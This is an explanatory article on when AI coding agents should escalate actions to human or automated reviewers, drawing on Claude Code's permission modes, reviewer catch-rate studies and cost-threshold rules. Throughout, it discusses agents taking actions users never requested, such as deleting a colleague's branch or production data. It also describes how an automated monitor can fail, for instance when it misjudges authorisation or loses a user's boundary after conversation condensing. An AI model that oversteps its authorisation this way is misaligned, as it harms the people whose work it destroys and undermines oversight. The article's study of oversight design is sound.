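# Selective escalation in place of fixed approval gates for AI agents

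## Approval gates, escalation and deferral: what the terms mean

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a person's task in steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Some of those steps can do damage, so developers often build in an approval gate, a fixed point where the agent must stop until a person approves. Escalation is the broader term for passing a case or action to a person, or to a stronger model, to decide. A gate escalates everything that reaches it, whether or not anything looks wrong. Selective escalation passes on only the actions flagged by a rule, a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into categories) or a confidence estimate, and the rest run without review.

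As *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out, an agent that fails to escalate when it is wrong spreads errors at scale, while one that always escalates never reduces the work it was meant to take over.

### One task under five arrangements

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a rounding error in the company's invoices, tidy up afterwards and release the fix. The agent would edit a file, run the tests, delete a branch (a separate line of work in the project's version history) that looks abandoned, and deploy the new version to the live site. But a colleague has a week of work on that branch, and no other copy exists. Whether he loses it depends on who decides on the deletion and what information they have.

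In the strictest arrangement, the developer approves every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes close to this in its Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer bases her decision on the text of the command and whatever she remembers about the project. She approves the edit, then the tests, and by the time the deletion comes up she is approving out of habit. Mistakes in this arrangement are approvals given without thought, though the log will show that a person signed off.

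Requiring approval for listed steps moves most of the decision to an earlier moment, when someone writes down which commands need a person's approval. That person knows the form of a command but nothing about the case in which it will run. If the list covers releases but not branches, the developer gets a prompt only for the deployment, and the agent deletes her colleague's work without asking. In Claude Code, users write allow, ask and deny rules, and a mode called acceptEdits lets file edits and common file commands, including deletions, run without a prompt inside the working directory. The ask rules match a command as written, so a differently worded command with the same effect may not trigger them.

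Another arrangement has the agent estimate its chance of being right about each step and ask the developer only when the estimate falls below a threshold. With an 80% threshold, the agent makes the edit (rated at, say, 97%) and runs the tests (99%) without asking. If it rates the deletion at 60%, it asks the developer a single question, about the step that needs one. But if it rates the deletion at 95% because it noticed only that the branch had been inactive for a month, it deletes the branch without asking and the work is lost. The typical mistake is therefore one the agent was confident about. An underconfident agent causes a milder problem by asking many questions about steps that would have been fine.

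Learning to defer trains a rule that sends a case to a person when the person is likelier to be right than the model. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor does even worse on that kind, the model should make the call despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is strong, the model should defer more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest. In the coding task, the rule would use records of how often the agent and the developer had each been right about similar steps. It might send the branch decision to her but leave the deployment settings to the agent if she has a poor record on those. The rule goes wrong when the records don't fit the case, for instance because they come from branches she created herself. Madras and colleagues also assume that the person has information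 the model lacks, which holds here only if the developer knows what her colleague is working on.

Finally, a second model can act as an automated reviewer and approve actions in place of the person, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the starting mode for new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans from August 2026. The user's own ask and deny rules still apply first, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains. Reads and ordinary edits in the working directory then pass without review, and almost everything else goes to the reviewer. In the requests that Claude Code sends, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions other than read-only lookups. Anthropic removes the results of those actions so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate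 the reviewer directly. As a result, the reviewer would not see a listing of the colleague's recent commits either.

By default, the classifier blocks production deploys and the deletion of stateful resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name, which should cover the branch. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. An automated reviewer can mistakenly allow a harmful action that no person ever sees, or block a harmless one and make the agent look for another approach.

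### Being unsure and needing permission

The deletion went wrong over a question of fact, whether the branch held unmerged work. The agent can check this itself, and a person asked about it might have to check too. The instruction "Tidy up afterwards" is unclear in a different way. It may cover only the agent's own temporary files, or old branches as well, and the code won't show which, so only the developer can answer. Questions to her should be about what she wants, because asking her to confirm facts the agent could have checked wastes the review.

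The deployment differs from both. Suppose the tests pass, the agent puts the fix at 99%, and the developer clearly wants it released, but she has told the agent to wait until she has looked at it. No doubt remains about the facts or about her wishes, and the agent must still stop. Claude Code's auto mode treats an instruction of this sort as a reason to block until the user lifts it in a later message. The agent's own judgment that the condition has been met does not count. (The protection has a hole. Claude Code does not store such instructions as rules, and the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the boundary can vanish when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic advises a deny rule for anyone who wants a hard guarantee.)

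The user can also give the agent permission, and Anthropic asks that it be specific. If the user tells the agent it may force-push (overwrite a project's shared history), the permission counts only if the user also names the branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user grants standing approval.

Steps that need permission need a rule that ignores the agent's confidence, because a confidence threshold isn't enough even if it is strict. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take the person's preference as the correct answer, so the agent's single probability covers both doubt about facts and doubt about what the person wants. The stakes enter their model through the review cost (what one review costs) and the error cost (what one wrong action costs if it goes through). A higher error cost raises the threshold, but the best threshold stays below 100% as long as the review cost is above zero, so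 an agent that is certain goes ahead however much is at stake. A rule that ignores confidence also helps when the agent is certain but wrong.

Anthropic graded severity and user authorization separately in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. On the severity scale, which ran from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting those rows gets the same severity score whether or not the user asked for it, but only the unrequested deletion is a failure of the agent to stay within its instructions.

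### From unreadable characters to agents that ask

The idea of a machine that declines to answer dates from about 1957, when C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a design for machines that read characters printed on cheques and other business documents (reprinted in Agrawala, 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). The system had one channel for each character and another for rejection. It assigned a loss to each outcome, larger for a rejection than for a correct reading and largest for a misreading, and chose the decision with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then derived a general relation between such a system's error rate and its rejection rate.

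Machine-learning researchers developed this reject option into selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is too low. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) formally defines a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier paired with a selection function that gives the probability of answering on each input. This definition doesn't cover what happens to rejected cases. In *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026) see this as a weakness, since a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the expert who receives it. They also note that nobody has thoroughly investigated the benefit of rejection in work shared with people.

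Madras and colleagues replaced Chow's fixed penalty for declining to decide with the actual loss of the decision-maker who receives the case, and proved that the reject option is the special case in which that loss is constant. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (2026) studies attackers who steer cases to the weaker decision-maker or overload the experts with cases.

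DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe that each tool call an agent makes contains an implicit choice not to ask. Their tests, though, use one-off yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a guest will cancel a hotel booking. These are closer to Chow's characters than to a chain of edits, deletions and deployments in which one step changes the next.

### Calibration, and counting what a reviewer stops

Letting an agent's confidence decide when it asks for approval works only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches the agent's actual success rate. Of the actions a calibrated agent rates 90% likely to be right, 90% are right. If six of ten such actions turn out right, the agent is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated agent would get six or fewer right only about once in eighty batches of ten. Eight, nine or ten right would not settle whether the agent is calibrated, because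 ten actions are too few to reveal anything but large errors.

Calibration alone isn't enough for an agent to know which action to ask about. The agent that rated all ten actions at 90% was perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 80% lets them all through, including the wrong one. If another agent rates eight of the same actions at 100% and two at 50%, and the wrong action is one of those two, it is also calibrated. The same threshold then sends those two actions to the developer and catches the error.

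A model's estimate of its own accuracy can also be close on average but far off for particular groups of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the escalation rate of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to infer that the model estimated its own accuracy at 80%, when the true figure was 78%. By group, the inferred estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low for loan applications to 27 points too high for Wikipedia comments.

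Three ratios describe a review arrangement. The escalation rate, *e*, is the share of all actions sent to a reviewer. The flagged share, *r*, is the share of harmful actions that the escalation rule sends to a reviewer. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of the harmful actions sent to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Suppose agents take 200 actions, 10 of them harmful. With a gate on every action, *e* and *r* are both 100%, and if the reviewer stops 4 of the 10 harmful actions, *h* is 40%. A selective rule might send 30 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, so *e* is 15% and *r* is 80%. If the reviewer, with more time for each action, stops 6 of those 8, *h* is 75%.

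The share of all harm that people stop is *r* × *h*, which is 40% for the gate and 60% for the selective rule. If the reviewer's catch rate had stayed at 40%, the selective rule would have stopped only 32%. Because the rule misses some harm, the reviewer has to check what it does send more closely, and must catch at least 50% of the harm in it to match the gate. This calculation treats all harmful actions as equally bad, although some are worse than others.

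Real catch rates can be very low. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in an ordinary permission prompt. 143 of them refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so neither figure applies directly to a working team. On these figures, if the classifier were used as an escalation rule, with a person deciding on whatever it flagged, its flagged share would be 89%. Testers with an unchanged catch rate would then stop about 12% of the dangerous commands, slightly fewer than when they saw every prompt.

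The testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% of the time after fifty or more prompts, which suggests that fewer prompts help. Even at the early rate, though, refusals would stop only 15% of the dangerous commands. Most of any larger gain would have to come from reviewers who know why a case has reached them and have what they need to judge it. The remaining question is whether fewer, better-chosen reviews can stop as much harm as reviewing everything.

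## Measuring what an existing gate catches and what it costs

Before a team replaces an approval gate with fewer reviews, it needs to know how much harm the gate stops today. The easiest figure to collect is the approval rate, the share of prompts that people approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, put the rate in Claude Code at 93%, and in August Anthropic reported 97%. The company takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

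If most prompts are safe, good reviewing also produces a high approval rate. Suppose a team sees 10,000 prompts, 200 of them for harmful actions, and refuses 300, for an approval rate of 97%. Those refusals could include all 200 harmful actions, in which case the gate works very well. If the team refused at random, they would include only about 6, and the gate would be nearly useless. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, and a perfect reviewer's would be 98%.

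The rate also leaves out every action that never produced a prompt. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A harmful command that runs under such a rule counts as neither an approval nor a refusal, so a gate can look strict in the logs even when much of the risk never reaches it.

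Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as closer scrutiny of plans, which is plausible, but a rejection rate is ambiguous for the same reason an approval rate is. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and a developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another.

Surveys give better evidence that people review code and agent actions differently. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers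 in general. Still, they fit with *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) concluded from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a stable preference.

### Planting commands known to be dangerous

Calculating the catch rate requires knowing how many harmful actions reached the reviewer, and in ordinary work nobody has that number. A team can instead plant a known number of harmful actions among the real ones and count how many the reviewer refuses.

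In Anthropic's tester study, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. A research vendor recruited the 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

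The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions lengthened, while the classifier's stayed flat. A team that planted commands only in the first few minutes of each session would therefore overstate its gate's catch rate, possibly by a factor of three.

It's hard to know which way the study's artificial setting pushed the result. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than a developer who could lose a database. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real dangerous commands can look ordinary.

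Other studies found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved actions one at a time stopped about 60% of the overreach, while a second group that relied on automated review stopped about 54%. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats.

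These results differ from Anthropic's partly because harmful actions were so common. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in a session of routine ones. The game's players also knew what they were looking for. Someone who expects every third prompt to be dangerous reads prompts differently from someone who has just approved fifty harmless ones, so a team that plants too many dangerous cases will overestimate how vigilant its reviewers are on an ordinary day.

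A planted test also has to count false blocks, the harmless actions that a reviewer refuses, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every threat. In Wauters's game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to clear old build files, 45% of the time.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs each dangerous task with a safe version that has the same request and command, but the command runs a harmless tool. Automated reviewers that judged by text blocked both versions. If they had been tested only on the dangerous tasks, they would have seemed to be detecting danger when they were only reacting to the wording.

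Few teams can run a thousand tests, but a few dozen can be enough to expose a bad gate. If reviewers refuse 4 of 30 planted commands, the measured catch rate is 13%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. That rules out a 90% catch rate, but the range is too wide to tell whether a change in the prompt's design has moved the rate from 10% to 20%.

### What a person adds after the machine

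Anthropic gave the testers and the classifier the same commands, so its figures also show how often the two agreed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. They agreed on the other commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
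| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands. A tester reviewing each of them as a second check would have stopped 6, or about 5%, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers and the classifier made mistakes independently, testers would have stopped about 16. Commands that got past the classifier also tended to get past people, as one would expect if some dangerous commands look more harmless than others.

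If the classifier instead only flagged commands and a person decided, the overall catch rate would be 13%, because these testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. That figure assumes people would treat a flagged command like an ordinary prompt. A warning might well make them look harder, but the study didn't test this.

The classifier does less well on real mistakes than on planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee authorized, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A person might add more than 5% in these cases, since the user knows what she agreed to. But an employee had refused each of the 52 actions or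 someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out harm that nobody noticed, and can't show how people and the classifier compare on the hardest cases.

### Harm in real sessions

Planted commands measure detection. Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by having a model grade flagged Claude Code sessions for severity and user authorization. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come from accounts that had opted in to data use. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an unrequested action that scored 7 or more for severity, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

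This result comes from people doing their own work, which is an advantage, but it is weaker than it looks as a comparison of the two gates because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose 1,000 sessions in each mode produce 6 serious incidents, and the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions but 250 of the automatic ones. The shares are then 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the harm is the same. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

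Users also chose their own mode, and that choice is correlated with other things that affect harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If auto mode follows the same pattern, experienced users account for a disproportionate share of its sessions, and they may give clearer instructions. The kind of work may also differ, because Anthropic recommends that users review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and those who follow that advice put the most dangerous work in the manual group.

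The grader is another weak point. If the model that graded the sessions has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will miss the harm that the classifier let through, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Randomly assigning sessions to modes would settle most of these doubts.

The Decoder also reports that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its work steps, against 5% for new users, which suggests that people don't supervise only at the gate. A team that removes approval prompts may keep those interruptions, and it should record them separately when it measures what people stop.

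### The condition for replacing a gate

Under a selective rule, people stop a share *r* × *h* of all harm, the flagged share times the catch rate on escalated cases. A gate that puts every action before a person stops a share *h*₀, its own catch rate. Both arrangements face the same actions, so the number of actions and the proportion that are harmful cancel out, which leaves the condition

*r* × *h* ≥ *h*₀.

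The team doesn't need to know how common harm is, which is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. If standing rules already let some harmful actions past the old gate, the team should count those as missed when calculating *h*₀.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 actions are harmful. If reviewers check every action but are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they stop 27. If a rule instead escalates 500 actions, including 160 of the harmful ones, and reviewers catch 60% of those 160, they stop 96, more than three times as many with a twentieth of the reviews. A careful gate that catches 90% of all harmful actions would stop 180.

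| Arrangement | Actions a person reviews | Harmful actions stopped, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive gate (13.6% caught) | 10,000 | 27 |
| Selective rule, reviewers catch 17% | 500 | 27 |
| Selective rule, reviewers catch 60% | 500 | 96 |
| Selective rule, reviewers catch everything | 500 | 160 |
| Careful gate (90% caught) | 10,000 | 180 |

This selective rule cannot match the careful gate, however good its reviewers are, because it leaves 40 harmful actions unflagged. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only the other 160. To match a gate that catches 90% of harmful actions, a rule must flag at least 90% of them, and more if its reviewers ever make mistakes. Anthropic accepts a version of this point for its own classifier, calling the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

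To match the inattentive gate, reviewers under the selective rule need to catch only 17% of the harmful actions they receive, about the share the testers caught at the start of a session. If fewer prompts only kept people as alert as they are in the first few minutes, the selective rule would stop about as much harm as the inattentive gate with 95% fewer reviews.

The 60% is an assumption. Under the rule, 32% of escalated actions are harmful, compared with 2% before. That is close to the mix in Wauters's game and Yan's simulated day, where people caught about two thirds and 60%, though those people were in a game or an experiment. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 in the first group, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach,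 20 percentage points less. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, 133 had a participant's explicit approval. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the study doesn't show that fewer prompts made people less careful. But a team can't assume that fewer prompts make people more careful, so it has to plant cases among the escalated actions too.

How much the 40 unflagged actions matter depends on what they are. If they only overwrite scratch files, the rule is better than the count suggests, but if one of them deletes a customer database, it may be much worse. When the damage varies this much, a team should add up the estimated losses on each side and compare the totals.

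### What the reviews cost

Human review is often the largest running cost of an agent. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates in *Where AI agents pay off* that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of a customer service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge, account for 20 to 25%. On these figures, halving the number of reviews would cut variable costs by at least 35%, compared with at most 12.5% for halving the token bill.

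These are McKinsey's own estimates, and the proportions vary by task. The firm notes that token costs are much larger for work such as generating code.

In banks, this expense comes from reviewing only some of an agent's runs. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of them. If the cost shares for customer service also hold for onboarding, one expert review costs roughly 14 to 38 times as much as the tokens for one run. Such a bank already reviews selectively, so to save money it would have to choose cases better or make each review quicker.

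Reviews also delay the agent's work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. That includes waiting for instructions and feedback, so approval gates cause only part of it. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its Teams and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). However, those users chose the mode and may already have been more productive.

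Fewer prompts don't always mean less work for people. In Yan's study, the group with standing rules saw about 40% fewer prompts than the group that approved each action, but their total time, including setting up the rules, was not reliably lower. An escalated case, if judged properly, also takes longer than a routine prompt. In the example above, suppose an inattentive reviewer spends 5 seconds on each of 10,000 prompts, or about 14 hours in all. If each of the 500 escalated cases takes two minutes, the selective rule takes nearly 17 hours, more reviewer time than the gate it replaces. However, it uses only about 10 minutes of review for each harmful action stopped, compared with about 31 for the gate.

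Some gates are worth keeping for reasons other than the errors they catch. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. A bank may need a named person to sign off on a loan refusal, whatever that person's catch rate. Pan adds that the bank should still be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls. A team that keeps a gate for this reason should record the reason, because the signature alone doesn't show that anyone is catching errors.

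At one minute per action, the careful gate takes about 167 hours of review, 150 more than the selective rule, and stops 84 more harmful actions. Each extra stop takes about an hour and three quarters of a reviewer's time. That is well worth it if the typical harmful action destroys a week of a colleague's work, but not if someone can undo it in ten minutes.

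## Working out when a question to a person is worth its cost

A team can weigh reviewer time against prevented harm one action at a time. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of being right about an action. If it goes ahead, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_w, where c_w is the error cost. If it asks, a person spends the review cost, c_l. Assume for now that the person always decides correctly. Asking is then cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − *p*) × c_w, which rearranges to

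*p* < 1 − c_l/c_w.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for a calibrated agent, this threshold gives the lowest expected cost. Their result applies Chow's reject rule to agents. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for a choice between two answers: if declining to answer costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should answer only when one of them has a probability above 80%.

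Only the ratio between the loss from an error and the loss from a review matters, so a team can measure errors in reviews. If an error is as bad as 4 reviews, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 75%. At 20 reviews the threshold is 95%, and at 1,000 it is 99.9%. If a review takes one minute, those errors would be a bad edit that takes 4 minutes to fix, a failed release that takes 20, and a deleted branch that takes about two working days to rebuild. An agent that is 90% sure of each action should make the edit without asking, because the expected loss is 0.4 minutes, less than the review would take. It should ask about the release and the deletion, where the expected losses are 2 minutes and 100 minutes.

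Each kind of action therefore needs its own threshold for asking a person. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) applies this idea to Chow's rule by letting the penalty for declining vary from case to case. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold as the stakes rise.

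Chow also showed that a confidence threshold determines how many more questions it takes to prevent one more error. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, the slope at any point on a curve of errors against rejections equals the error probability at which the system starts rejecting cases. At a 95% confidence threshold, that probability is 5%, so about 20 more questions prevent one more error. A team that can't put a money value on an error can instead set the threshold by asking its reviewers how many routine checks they would do to prevent one.

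The rule's demand for accurate probabilities is harder to meet, but they only need to be accurate enough to show which side of the threshold an action falls on. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore too strict in objecting that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

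At 99.9%, though, even the right side is hard to establish. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the number of error-free independent checks a team needs to be 95% confident that an error rate is below a given limit. The number is about 3,000 for a limit of one in a thousand and 59 for one in twenty.

### Reviewers who miss errors or refuse good work

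Real reviewers miss things. With a catch rate of *h*, a question prevents an expected loss of *h* × (1 − *p*) × c_w, and the threshold becomes

1 − c_l/(*h* × c_w).

If an error does as much harm as 4 reviews' worth of time and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the threshold drops from 75% to about 69%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it falls below zero, so asking is never worth the time. Even if the action were certain to be wrong, the question would take the time of one review and prevent on average about half a review's worth of harm.

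| Error cost, in reviews | Reviewer catches everything | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 69% | Never ask |
| 20 | 95% | 94% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.88% | 99.3% |

The worse the reviewer, the fewer questions the agent should ask. This doesn't make it safe for the agent to go ahead with an action it rates at 40%, because the rule compares only acting with asking. A team with inattentive reviewers can also drop the action, send it to an automated reviewer or improve the reviews.

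The adjusted rule still assumes that reviewers never refuse a good action, though the players in Wauters's game often did. Let *f* be the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses and c_b the cost of each such refusal. Asking now has an extra expected cost of *p* × *f* × c_b, and the agent should ask when

*p* < (*h* × c_w − c_l) / (*h* × c_w + *f* × c_b).

If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each error costs as much as 4 reviews, asking her is worthwhile when the agent's confidence is below 69%. If she also refuses 20% of good actions, and each refusal costs as much as 2 reviews, that threshold falls to 61%. When each error costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the same refusal rate lowers the threshold only from 99.88% to 99.83%. Needless refusals are therefore mainly a reason to ask less often when a mistake would be minor.

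Lonkar proposes a simpler rule for reading financial documents: a field should be reviewed only if its chance of being correct is below 1 − r − c_l/c_w, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review, c_l is the cost of a review and c_w is the cost of an error. This rule is the special case in which a reviewer spoils good entries as often as she misses bad ones, and both mistakes cost the same. If r is 20% and an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 55%. The rule suits a reviewer who works out the answer afresh, whereas the catch rate suits one who approves or refuses the agent's proposal. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves out delays in the review queue and differences in skill between reviewers.

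All these rules use low confidence as the sign that a question will help, but sometimes no answer would change what the agent does. For example, an agent may not know which of two colleagues owns a branch, but would leave it alone either way. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent estimate the value of an answer. It assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the possible answers to each candidate question, and calculates how much better its best action would be on average after hearing the answer. It asks only if the gain exceeds the cost of the question.

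Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, whereas a plain confidence threshold needed retuning for each task and each penalty for asking a question. However, the researchers chose the payoffs themselves, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. The results show that the method responds to the stakes it is given, but not how a team would determine those stakes.

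### What belongs in the two costs

A question takes reviewer time and can also delay the team. Suppose an error would set the team back 20 minutes and a review takes one minute, so the agent should ask when it is less than 95% confident. If the answer takes an hour to arrive, and the delay sets the team back the equivalent of another four minutes, the question takes up five minutes in total and the threshold drops to 75%. If the agent has other work to do while it waits, the delay may set the team back by almost nothing.

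Delay also depends on how many other questions are waiting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long approvals wait. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The downside of a question therefore includes the time it adds to everyone else's wait, which an agent deciding about its own action doesn't see.

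Reversible errors are less harmful if someone notices them. Suppose a developer can restore an overwritten file in 2 minutes if she notices straight away, but loses 200 minutes if she doesn't. If a review takes one minute, a team that counts only the 2 minutes would set the confidence threshold at 50%. If she misses 5% of these mistakes, the expected loss is nearly 12 minutes and the threshold should be about 92%.

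Damage elsewhere may also remain after the agent's own system is restored. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats external impact as a separate kind of error, measured by the effects and costs that remain after a restore. If an agent emails customers because database rows were deleted, a backup can bring back the rows but can't recall the emails.

Sometimes the person who answers the question isn't the one who suffers from the error. In the invoice example, answering a question about the old branch takes the developer a minute, while deleting the branch loses her colleague a week of work. If she counts only the four minutes it would take her to apologise, she sets the threshold at 75%, but counting his 40 hours raises it above 99.9%. Lonkar recommends that business, control and risk owners define the loss together, which makes it harder for the people who pay for reviews to leave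 out other people's losses.

When a team can't estimate a loss, such as the harm from leaking a customer's medical records, it can set limits instead. Lonkar suggests a maximum error rate for each critical category of unreviewed work, and a maximum share of cases sent to reviewers, based on how many they can handle. The team looks for an escalation threshold that meets all the limits on one set of cases, then checks it on another. If no threshold does, the system isn't fit to run unreviewed, and the team shouldn't loosen the limits after seeing the errors. Each critical category needs its own limit because a good average can hide a high error rate in one of them.

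*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) takes a similar approach from the user's side, with a budget for how often an agent may interrupt.

A cap on reviews still implies how many reviews it is worth doing to prevent one error. If the cap forces the threshold down to 90%, the team is acting as though preventing an error is worth 10 reviews. If the team believes the true figure is nearer 1,000, its cap is too low.

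### When to ask during a long run

The rules so far treat each action on its own, but the value of an answer changes during a run. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at points from 10% to 90% of the way through the expected run. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment measured the value of an answer at each point, but not whether an agent would have known to ask.

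On short tasks where the agent had to choose and use software tools, timing mattered a lot when the missing information was the goal. Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the missing information arrived | Goal | Input, such as which data source to use |
|---|---|---|
| Included from the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
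| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

If we treat these figures as chances of success, a question about the goal at the 10% point raises the chance by 0.38, so it is justified if avoiding a failure is worth more than about 2.6 reviews. At the halfway point the gain is 0.04, and avoiding a failure would have to be worth more than 25 reviews. By 70% the answer no longer improves the chance of success.

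The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On a set of code repair tasks, information about the goal still helped at the 90% point (0.71, against 0.46 without it), and on simulated office work its timing made no reliable difference. The goal figures for the tool tasks also rest on only 18 combinations of task and model. The better-supported reason to settle the goal early is that in all three settings, agents wasted more work the later the answer arrived.

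Asking at once has a drawback too, because a few more steps might show the agent that it doesn't need help. Optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop gathering evidence and act, deals with this trade-off. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies it to a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one partway through its answer. The small model keeps updating its estimate of its own eventual success. If it had to choose between handing over now and finishing alone, it should hand over when that estimate falls below

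q − c_l/c_w + (steps left × cost per step)/c_w.

Here q is the chance that the helper gets the task right, and c_l is the cost of handing over. On the last step the final term disappears, and if the helper is perfect, the rest reduces to Chow's rule. Earlier in the run the threshold is higher, because handing over also saves the cost of the remaining steps.

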